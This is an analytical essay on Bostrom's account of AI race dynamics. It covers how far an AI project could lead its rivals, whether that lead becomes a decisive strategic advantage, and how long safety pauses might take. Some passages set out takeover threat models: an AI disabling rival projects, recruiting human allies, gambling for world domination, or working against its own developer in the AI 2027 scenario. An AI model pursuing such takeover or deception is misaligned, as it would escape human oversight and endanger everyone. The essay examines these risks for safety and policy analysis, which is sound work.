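In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows the leader and benefits followers. The front rider in a bicycle race pushes through the air while the others shelter behind. Similarly, a technology leader funds the experiments that fail, and its followers copy what worked. The leader may also face burdens that followers escape, such as special taxes, expropriation or an antitrust case.

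Bostrom thinks a follower in a technology race can fall too far behind to benefit from the leader's work, just as a cyclist can fall too far back to be sheltered from the wind by the rider ahead. The follower may no longer understand the leader's advances, or those advances may work only on a more advanced platform that the follower lacks. A leader far enough ahead may also be able to stop its secrets from leaking or sabotage its rivals.

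Soviet atomic espionage is an example of this. The Soviet Union could use what its spies sent because it had built a strong community of physicists in the 1920s and 1930s. A country without such people might have gained very little from the same documents. If Bostrom is right, a small lead tends to shrink because the follower is close enough to copy, but a large one may last or even grow. A frontrunner cannot assume that a twelve-month lead is twice as good as a six-month lead.

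He also explains why an AI project might leak less than other organisations. Large human organisations struggle to keep trade secrets because their members have interests of their own. The parts of an AI system need not have separate preferences, so a competitor would have no disgruntled employees to hire or bribe, and the system could pursue a secret plan for a long time. However, this applies only once the AI does most of the work. Until then, the project depends on human staff, who can be hired away or bribed. This is also the period when a frontrunner would have to do any safety work that must precede the takeoff.

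In an endnote, Bostrom admits that a seed AI, an early system that can improve itself, might be especially easy to steal because it is software, which a thief could send over a network or carry out on a memory device. Larks, a reader in Katja Grace's 2014 discussion, also compared AI with nuclear weapons. A country that leaves a joint AI project might need only "to steal some thumb drives", while one that leaves a joint nuclear project still has to build reactors and obtain fissile material.

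This strengthens Larks's objection that a rival with the leader's code could run it at once. Larks considered that the leader might disguise the code, but replied that any rival able to monitor the leader so closely was probably a government, which could afford a team to reverse-engineer the code. The replies that a rival might lack suitable computers or be reluctant to abandon its own approach explain a delay of weeks or months more easily than one of years.

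For finished models, a leak in 2023 supports Larks. Meta had shared the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them can run the model. About a week later, someone posted LLaMA's weights online, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

Stolen weights let a thief run the leader's system as it was when stolen, but don't provide the staff who built it or the methods for building the next one. The lag may therefore fall to almost nothing, then grow again as the leader improves its system. The leader loses this advantage if the stolen system can do AI research itself. A seed AI would give the thief much of the leader's ability to make progress, and the thief would mainly need enough computers to run it.

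### How many rivals there are, and how alike

The size of a lead also depends on chance and the number of contestants. The calculation for note 21 at the end of the previous section took the spread of finishing times from the Cold War races. The example here uses a round number for simplicity. It assumes that finishing times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months, so about two thirds of projects finish within a year of the average date. The table shows the expected gap in months between the first and second to finish. Bostrom also assumes a bell curve, but the 12-month figure and the resulting gaps are not his.

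| Number of projects | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

If projects are independent, going from ten contestants to a hundred shortens the expected lead by only about two months. Most of the added projects finish near the average date, while the winner finishes well ahead of it, when few projects do. Adding projects makes both the winner and the runner-up earlier, but it also moves them into a range of dates when any given project is even less likely to finish. For large numbers of projects, n, the gap between them shrinks very slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√(ln n).

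The slow decline in the lead depends on the shape of the curve. If finishing times were instead spread evenly over a fixed window with the same standard deviation, the window would be about 42 months long. Two projects would finish about 14 months apart on average, much as before, but with a hundred projects the average gap between the first two would be only 12 days, because a fixed window has no thin tail in which one project can finish far ahead of the rest. Nobody knows which shape suits AI projects better, so the slow decline is a weaker result than it looks.

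Bostrom expects only a handful of serious contestants. There might be more if there were many basic approaches to try, but he thinks many of those would probably be dead ends.

Lead times also vary a lot around the averages. Two independent projects finish 13.5 months apart on average, but there is a 28 per cent chance that they finish within six months of each other. A frontrunner that relied on the average and delayed six months for safety would lose its lead more than one time in four.

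The columns with correlations show what happens if projects share methods. Projects that use the same published algorithms tend to get stuck on the same problems and benefit from the same breakthroughs. A problem that delays every project by a year changes the date of the first superintelligence but not the gap between projects, because only differences between them produce a lead. If every pair of projects has a correlation of ρ and the overall spread stays the same, the expected gap is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the projects were independent.

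In this model, a correlation of 0.9 between two projects reduces the expected lead to 4.3 months, the same as for a hundred independent projects. How much competitors have in common can therefore matter more than how many there are.

### Openness and the room to pause

What developers publish partly determines how much they have in common. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered what would happen if they released their code and scientific ideas as promptly as possible. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so he expected more projects near the front and smaller gaps between them.

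Bostrom was most worried about pausing. Some part of the control problem may depend on the details of a particular AI, so that nobody can solve it until the rest of the system is highly developed. The leader would then have to stop making the system smarter and finish the control work, which Bostrom imagines taking six months. In the table, the average lead among five independent projects is two months longer than that. At a correlation of 0.9, the average lead is less than half of the six months needed. With a large pool of projects close behind, at least one is likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

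A close race also makes it harder to use a safe but inefficient system. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a leader well ahead of its rivals could use it for a while as it looked for a better method.

Bostrom also sees advantages in openness. Outsiders who can examine a system may find dangers that its developers missed, and he suspects that developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because tests of capability give clearer feedback. Rivals who expect to share in the benefits also have less reason to rush. He favours openness about safety techniques and about a project's goals, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

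Bostrom considers a compromise in which a project publishes early and stops as the critical stage approaches. The project would lose little by publishing its early results, since they would have spread by then anyway. But a policy the project can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits. Flerov's experience suggests that rivals may also notice when the papers stop, a problem Bostrom does not discuss here.

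Even with complete openness, the leader would keep some lead, because copying an idea takes time and effort. Bostrom notes that firms do original research partly to build the skill they need to keep up with others' work. A follower that only reads papers may therefore be unable to use them.

### Copying models, hiring staff and withholding chips

AI developers today can also catch up by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, so it does not need the leader's code or weights. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The same month, DeepSeek reported that it had distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller models, and that one of these did better than a similar model trained by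 trial and error without R1's answers.

Distillation works best against a leader that sells access to its system, as the main AI companies do. The leader can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning, and can prevent most of it by keeping its best system for internal use. A follower that only imitates should find it hard to overtake the model it learns from, so distillation is better at closing a gap than at reversing it. It is unclear how many months distillation saves, because an outsider cannot easily separate what DeepSeek may have copied from what its own engineers achieved.

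Some leading developers release their models' weights for anyone to download and adapt. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of advanced open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release them, and large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries. It proposes that the degree of openness should depend on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Without a common rule, a careful frontrunner can't be sure that the projects just behind it will withhold their weights, and each release gives every other follower a better starting point.

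Staff who change companies take with them knowledge that is in neither the papers nor the weights, such as which experiments failed. Bostrom listed the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI to help it catch up, some of them with extremely large pay offers. Secrecy can lead more staff to leave, because many researchers want to publish and build a reputation, and they may leave a company that forbids publishing for one that allows it.

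Chip export controls, by contrast, make it harder for followers to catch up. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips. The policy resembles Groves's attempt to corner uranium, and it should matter more as algorithms spread, because computing power is one of the few remaining differences between leaders and followers. But a government can quickly loosen such controls. In April 2025 the United States restricted a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it agreed to allow sales again.

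The uranium case suggests that a determined follower will look for other supplies, though advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium ore is to find. Export controls also don't slow competitors in the same country. If an American frontrunner's nearest rival is another American company, the controls can add a year to the frontrunner's lead over China without giving it more time for safety work.

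## When a lead of months becomes a decisive advantage

Bostrom first compares the historical gaps with the length of a takeoff. If a takeoff lasts a few weeks, a leader that starts three months ahead of its nearest rival will finish before the rival begins. If it lasts decades, the two will go through nearly all of it together. Either outcome is possible in a medium takeoff, because it lasts about as long as the historical gaps.

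The comparison is least reliable for the shortest gaps. If two AI projects were 23 days apart, like the first two human spaceflights, and each takeoff lasted four weeks, the second project would start its takeoff five days before the first finished. The leader would still be far ahead during that overlap, so the number of projects in takeoff at once doesn't show how far apart they are when they finish.

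Bostrom himself calls comparing the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff a "first-cut analysis". He says what matters is whether the projects finish close enough together that none of them has a decisive strategic advantage. If a takeoff starts slowly and speeds up, the distance between the projects tends to grow. He compares them to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, one some way behind the other. When the first passes the top and starts downhill, the gap widens, even though the second is pedalling as hard as before.

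### The six-month example

Bostrom illustrates the point with a medium takeoff that lasts one year. The leader's AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. It takes three more months to become superintelligent. The follower starts six months later and takes as long over each stage. When the leader has a superintelligence in month 12, the follower is still three months from the crossover and six months from superintelligence.

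Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could make permanent by disabling the other projects. The leader would be the only owner of a superintelligence for six months, and for the first three its rival's AI would still depend mainly on human effort.

The length of the whole takeoff hardly affects this result. The leader finishes before the follower's crossover if its lead is longer than the last stage of the takeoff, which runs from crossover to superintelligence. If a takeoff lasts ten years but its last stage takes only three months, a leader six months ahead finishes three months before the follower's crossover, even though the two projects spend nine and a half years in the takeoff together. If a takeoff lasts one year and its last stage takes nine months, a follower six months behind reaches its crossover three months before the leader finishes.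 A frontrunner therefore has to estimate the length of the last stage, which nobody has yet observed, to know whether its lead is long enough.

### How the gap widens in Bostrom's growth model

Bostrom gives a simple mathematical model of the takeoff in a box in chapter 4. It rests on one relation:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by the quality of that effort. It comes from the AI itself, the project's staff and the rest of the world. *Recalcitrance* is how hard it is to improve the AI further. It can rise as the easy improvements run out, but it can also fall, just as a jigsaw puzzle gets easier again when few pieces remain.

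In the main example, outside effort is constant and doubles the AI's capability every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in computing. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, recalcitrance must fall in inverse proportion to capability. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much as everyone else combined, so total effort has doubled. From then on, each gain in capability adds to the effort.

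If we set capability at the crossover to 1 and count t in months from that point, the solution is

capability = u / (1 − u), where u = ½ × 2^(t/18)

At the crossover, u is one half and capability is 1, as expected. Capability reaches 2 after 7.5 months, matching Bostrom's figure, and 1,000 after 17.97 months, which he gives as 17.9. At 18 months, u equals 1 and capability becomes infinite. Bostrom acknowledges that the model must fail before then because any real system would run into physical limits.

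The model's formula makes it easy to compare two projects, though he does not use the model this way. The table shows a leader and a follower on the same curve, six months apart.

| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.26 times |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 times |
| 15 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 times |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 7.9 times |
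| 17.97 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 260 times |

Before the crossover, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI 26 per cent more capable than the follower's, a difference the follower might not notice. A year after the crossover, the leader's AI is still little more than twice as capable. Most of the gap opens in the last month. The follower is six months behind in every row, and if the leader stopped at 1,000, the follower would catch up six months later.

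Much shorter leads also become large by the end. When the leader reaches 1,000, a project one month behind is at about 25, and a project one week behind is at about 100. If takeoffs resemble this curve, a lead far shorter than most of the historical gaps could be a large advantage.

In the last row, the follower passed its own crossover a year earlier, yet the leader still has a 260-fold advantage. A leader therefore doesn't need to finish before its rival's crossover to gain a large advantage, though the six-month example can give the impression that it does.

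These figures depend on the assumptions that the two projects follow identical curves, that the follower learns nothing from the leader, that the leader does nothing to slow the follower down, and that each AI puts all its ability into improving itself. They also express capability as a single number, and it is unclear what 260 times as much of it would allow a project to do. Bostrom describes the thousandfold level as speed superintelligence, by which he means a mind that can do what a human mind does, but much faster.

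Bostrom also leaves out the AI's own contribution until the crossover and then adds it all at once. In an endnote he says the change might be gradual. If we include the AI's contribution throughout, a six-month lead is worth a factor of 1.5 when the leader reaches the crossover, instead of 1.26. The last row of the table does not change, because by then both projects are well past the crossover.

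The result is far more sensitive to recalcitrance. In Bostrom's simpler example, recalcitrance is constant and all the effort comes from the AI, so growth is exponential. A leader with a fixed lead in months then stays ahead by the same factor in capability. With a six-month lead, that factor is 1.26 if capability doubles every 18 months and 64 if it doubles every month. If recalcitrance rises as the AI improves, growth is slower than exponential and the factor shrinks over time, even though the lead in months stays the same. The leader's advantage therefore grows as the table shows only if recalcitrance falls or the leader pulls further ahead in some other way.

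Bostrom gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. Once an AI has proved useful, its owners may be able to buy many more computers for it, and it can quickly absorb what people have put on the internet. A system that ran on a personal computer could be given thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars. But he admits the first AI at that level might need expensive supercomputers, which would be much harder to multiply. Today's leading systems are closer to the supercomputer case, and their developers have already trained them on much of the internet. Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is possible but less likely than a fast or medium one.

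### Whether one project could outgrow the rest

A project can be far ahead of its nearest rival and still be small compared with the world. Paul Christiano raised this objection in his 2014 guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group. A small group with better technology will do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

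Ten thousand times a billion dollars is ten trillion, about an eighth of the world's annual output at the time, which Christiano acknowledged in the comments would still be only a modest share. A 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

Christiano's figure depends on the size of the project. A project that spent a hundred billion dollars a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same ten trillion. His argument is therefore strongest against a small team that takes the world by surprise and weaker against a very large company or a state. It doesn't directly contradict the table, which compares the leader with one follower rather than with the whole economy. In the growth model, the leader's advantage over the follower rises from 260 to 10,000 in less than 19 hours, but this happens so close to the point where the formula breaks down that it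 tells us little about real AI.

Diegocaleiro, a participant in the discussion, replied that a project would not need to outproduce the whole world. It might be enough to control a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. The project could also steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war. He expected governments to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets before it could rob everyone else.

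Another participant, JoshuaFox, gave the example of the Spanish conquests in America, where a few hundred men defeated two large empires. Others objected that disease caused much of the defeat and that many local people joined the Spanish side. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied several years later that an AI could find human allies in the same way. The example is a fair objection to measuring power by budgets, but the Spanish also benefited because their opponents knew almost nothing about them, and an AI company's rivals would know a lot more about the company.

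Christiano conceded one way a small company might win. If a resource such as AI research suddenly became far more important, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent, but only if others had not foreseen the change and bought in beforehand. He also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they came as a surprise. But he rejected the idea that AI would be exceptional without such a change.

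Robin Hanson doubts that the change would be so fast. He debated the question in 2008 with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, using Yudkowsky's word "foom" for an explosion in one system's ability. When *Superintelligence* came out, Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom hardly mentioned the problem in 300 pages. That is a little harsh, since Bostrom spends many pages on recalcitrance, but most of them concern how quickly an AI might improve. He says much less about why everyone else wouldn't improve alongside it.

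According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. He also observes that no academic field has citations concentrated enough on a few papers to suggest that progress comes in large lumps. In a passage that Grace quotes, he adds that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more. If he is right, a six-month lead consists of many small improvements that a rival can copy or rediscover one at a time.

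Small improvements can still add up to a large lead if one project makes them much faster than the others. Grace points out that this would look much like a single jump, but that something valuable would presumably have to change for it to begin, and for Bostrom that change is the crossover.

In a podcast with Richard Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), Hanson argued that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly. However, a firm can't copy its best researcher a thousand times or redesign how its employees think, whereas an AI project might be able to do something close to both. The history of firms is good evidence about organisations of people, but it is hard to know how much it applies to one made mostly of software.

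### Leads in ideas and leads in months

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even without a sudden jump. He later found a mistake in his argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021).

He used "soft takeoff" to mean a change like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He thought that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years over everyone else would probably have been enough for world domination. If progress is ten times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and at a hundred times faster, about four months. Technology projects often have leads of this size. A project that kept its discoveries secret might keep such a lead for a few years, so one project might well gain a decisive strategic advantage.

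The claim about holding on to the lead was mistaken because Kokotajlo had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose that a leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year. The leader is a year ahead. If the rival starts discovering 1,000 ideas a year, the same secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas.

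Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars that speed up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both reach full speed. The same happens in the growth model, where each AI drives its own progress and the six-month lag never changes. If 90 per cent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance between them grows only slightly, so at the higher speed the second car is much less than three seconds behind. The wind represents published discoveries that every project can use.

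The benefit that Kokotajlo had expected from faster progress disappears if the leader's rivals speed up too. If progress becomes ten times faster, a decisive advantage may need a lead of only three years instead of thirty, but a leader's lead will also shrink tenfold if its stock of secrets has not grown. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

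His correction also affects Bostrom's six-month example. Before the crossover, most of the effort comes from outside the AI, and Grace noted that the rest of the world should then be improving at a similar pace. Suppose the leader enters the takeoff six months ahead, the speed of general progress triples before the crossover, and the leader's stock of secrets stays the same. The lead falls to two months. If the last stage still takes three months, the follower reaches its crossover a month before the leader finishes, instead of three months after. In the growth model, a two-month lead would still give the leader an 80-fold advantage by the time it reached 1,000. But the leader would need to keep that lead while both projects were improving quickly and had strong reasons to spy on each other.

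Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He listed several things that could lengthen a lead, such as the leader's appeal to talented staff and investors, or its power to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. But a project that keeps its discoveries secret gives up the income from selling them, which tends to shorten its lead. He still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead for a decisive advantage. One commenter suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as AI research, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would help enough.

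By then Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed less than it had seemed. Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Christiano's doubts were about companies and other smaller groups. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the United States, because it might gain control of the government through lobbying and political campaigns.

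### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom describes two ways the United States could have tried to turn its four-year nuclear monopoly into control of the world. The first was to build bombs as fast as possible and threaten to destroy the industry of any country that began a nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both supported launching or threatening a first strike. The second was to use the bomb as a bargaining chip to establish a strong international government with its own nuclear monopoly.

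In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States tried a version of the second approach. It offered to give up its nuclear monopoly if an international agency under the United Nations took control of nuclear technology and of uranium and thorium mining. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he rejected the plan.

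It isn't clear that the United States had a decisive advantage. JoshuaFox thought that it could have attacked Soviet cities with its few atomic bombs and built more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another participant, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The Americans had no intercontinental missiles, so their bombers would have had to get past strong Soviet air defences, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, a small group within it would have found that very hard.

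A four-year lead was therefore not obviously enough, although it was longer than almost all of the leads in Bostrom's list. But atomic bombs cannot be used to design better ones, so the American advantage grew only as fast as people could build factories and refine uranium, and it never widened like the leader's advantage in the growth model. The nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a long lead in one weapon may not be decisive, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that speeds up its own development.

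The American government also had reasons to hold back that an AI might not share. Bostrom notes that people rarely stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not normally risk all its territory for a one in ten chance of expanding it tenfold. Governments are often unsure what would follow a takeover, and some refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. Larks suggested that the United States would have turned down a gamble with even odds of world domination or destruction, while an AI that cared only about the size of its gains might accept it.

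A state that falls behind in AI today may also be better protected than the Soviet Union was in 1945, because it may already have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a disagreement about whether that protection would last. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

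Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a decisive lead could be dangerous even if the lead were not real. AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles a state has, so two states could honestly disagree about who was ahead. A state that believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike first in a crisis.

### Takeoff length and feedback in 2025 and 2026

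Recent forecasts often describe a takeoff by how much it would speed up overall technological progress. In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote that a century's worth of progress in a decade seemed likely if AI development continued without an agreement to slow down. That is a tenfold acceleration, at the lower end of Kokotajlo's range. Rendall and colleagues, who quote them, also report a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

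We can't infer the length of Bostrom's last stage from either figure, because both describe technology worldwide. If every project sped up tenfold, leads would shorten, as Kokotajlo found. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything outside the laboratory.

The kind of feedback also matters. Rendall and colleagues distinguish AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips and AI that helps produce more chips. A company can keep better software to itself. Better chips usually come from suppliers that sell to several AI developers, so they tend to help the leader's rivals too. Producing more chips also takes longer, because it requires building factories. A takeoff driven by software would therefore favour the leader more than one driven by hardware.

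AI already contributes to AI research, but people disagree about how much. In early 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* said the main American developers had begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering. Its author expected each developer's effective workforce to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI systems making up nearly all of it.

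A workforce a hundred times larger won't necessarily make progress a hundred times faster. If the new researchers all have to wait for the same computers, most of them will add little. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly accepts that AI will become central to AI development but expects friction to cancel much of the gain, because adding computing power and AI agents also adds repetition and waste. It expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In Bostrom's terms, effective effort would grow much more slowly than the number of agents, or recalcitrance would rise along with effort. If progress is linear, a six-month lead matters less as both projects improve.

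Others are doubtful for similar reasons. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a round-up of reactions to claims by the AI company Anthropic, quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, who points to bottlenecks in data and computing power. Miles Brundage, the reviewer of *Superintelligence*, also says he is less convinced than many others. The business professor Ethan Mollick sees some marketing in Anthropic's account, but also a lot of sincere belief. A company that sells AI has an interest in describing it as able to improve itself, so outside measurements would be more convincing than its own.

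Part of the disagreement is about words. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the nine economists who wrote a paper on the subject complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses. They want to know whether AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, will now grow faster.

At least three claims about AI's role in AI research are easy to confuse. The first is that AI helps with the research, which it already does. The second is that an AI has passed Bostrom's crossover, which nobody has shown for any developer's AI. The third is that the feedback is self-sustaining, so that progress keeps accelerating even if the developer adds no more staff or computers. An AI could pass the crossover without self-sustaining feedback if each improvement made the next one harder to find. A constant six-month lead would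 then give the developer a shrinking advantage.

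## How long the extra safety work might take

Early writers on AI safety expected a safe system to take longer to build than a careless one, but they did not say how much longer. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that developers could not wait until they needed a safety method to invent one and then add it to a finished design. If he was right, they have to choose the whole design with safety in mind, and much of the extra work comes early. Bostrom did not estimate the delay in *Superintelligence* either. In his 2017 paper on openness, he assumes a six-month pause to show what pausing would involve.

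A delay is hard to estimate without knowing what might cause it. In July 2017 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research organisation, listed possible causes, and he later published the list as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*.

### Problems that could stop a project

Soares imagines a company called DeepAI that has raced to build a general AI using neural networks and a lot of trial-and-error training. The system isn't dangerous yet, but a reckless company could get it to improve itself within a year. He asks what the staff might discover that would force them to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of it. He lists his answers under 17 headings, and three examples are representative.

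Suppose the staff want an alarm that goes off when the system has a kind of thought they want to prevent. They may be unable to read its thoughts well enough to sort them, because each one arises from many scattered parts of the system. The system may also change its internal language faster than their tools can follow. They would then have to rewrite much of the code just to collect the data, without slowing the system too much.

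The staff may also learn that the system's objectives differ from their own. They trained it by rewarding good results on huge amounts of data, but now they want it to work on a nanofabricator, a machine that builds things at the scale of molecules, and they have few examples of near-nanofabricators to train it on. The system may have a concept of a nanofabricator, but the staff have no tool for finding that concept inside it. Even if they found it, they might have no way to make the system work towards it.

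Problems may also start only when a project makes its system more capable. Soares imagines a system that allocates credit among its parts through an internal market. When it gets more resources, a few cliques of parts collect most of the wealth and the system stops working well. If problems like this appear at each new level of ability, a project may have to pause more than once, and it can learn little from a successful first pause about how long the next will last.

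When Soares mentions a duration, it is usually "many months" for a single repair, such as hardening the system against people who try to trick or blackmail it. He does not give a total for all the repairs. Three repairs of four months each would delay a team by a year if it had to do them in turn, or by four months if it could do them all at once. Soares expects the parts of such a system to depend on each other in undocumented ways, so that adding an alarm in one place breaks something elsewhere. That makes it harder to do the repairs at the same time.

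The introduction to the published list says that a careful group should hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, with a lead of more than a year, including ideas the group has kept to itself. This is a requirement for the lead, not an estimate of the delay, but it would make little sense if Soares and Yudkowsky expected the delay to be a few weeks. They also think the group would need to have spent the preceding years steering towards designs that are easier to align. *Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Those years might not add to the delay if the group could do the work alongside ordinary development.

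Soares worries that readers will take the list too literally. He thinks the real difficulty comes earlier and is more embarrassing, when the staff look inside the system, glimpse a plan to kill everyone, and have no idea how to change it. Allowing four months for the repair makes no sense if nobody knows how to do it.

Parts of the list look dated. Soares feared that developers would struggle to get a system to ask them sensible questions, which today's language models do in plain English. These models also write out much of their reasoning, which makes an alarm easier to build as long as the written reasoning reflects what drives their behaviour. But they are still large networks that nobody designed part by part, and developers have a limited understanding of how they work inside.

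A post on Anthropic's alignment science blog describes a routine that could be much quicker than a redesign. The developer audits the model at several points in its training. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the approximate cause, goes back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) and tries again. The delay is then the time for one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. If the same failure keeps coming back, the developer has to change its plans and may end up in the position of Soares's imaginary company.

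Soares's warning about removing symptoms also applies to this routine. If a team keeps fixing whatever its detectors find without solving the underlying problem, the detectors will eventually stop finding problems while the system is still unsafe. The team could then wrongly conclude after six weeks that it has finished.

### Figures from months to many years

Later writers have given figures, though often only as examples. In his 2024 Situational Awareness essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the leader might have to delay by, say, six months in the middle of the takeoff to be more sure of safety. He considered a two-year lead healthy and thought a two-month lead would leave no margin. He expected a delay because the takeoff would present new technical problems, but he did not derive the six months from a list of them.

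*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has a similar figure of about half a year in one of its two endings. In that ending, the leading American company finds in late 2027 that its best AI is working against it. The company shuts that AI down, goes back to an earlier model, builds new ones whose reasoning people can read, and has a safe superintelligence by the following spring. The repair succeeds because Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to write one ending in which it does.

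Some plans take the available time as given and propose how to use it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice for a responsible company whose competitors will overtake it within 1 to 12 months unless it hurries. Under "Plan C", in which the company cannot count on a government to slow its rivals, the advice is to use most of the lead for one pause and keep the rest for the work that follows. The plan includes a warning that this is too little time for a high degree of safety, and that an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, written for an imaginary developer called Magma, counts a coordinated pause of more than four months as long.

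Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks for more time in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI companies more reliably, align and test models, and work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

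He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a serious way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. If he is right, a year of delay is worth more now than it was in 2023.

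In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted developers to slow down and thought the right choices could make the risks very small. The next day, Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues do not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with help from AI.

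Lifland's group had published its own proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. In the announcement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the proposal, explains how the decade would go. Developers keep improving AI under joint supervision until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems for alignment research. Alexander says this stage lasts about ten years, but he also expects people to hand some powers to aligned AIs around 2040, which leaves about five years for the research.

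Without an agreement, superintelligence in the same scenario arrives only two months after AI outperforms top experts, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. Plan A would stretch a similar step to about five years.

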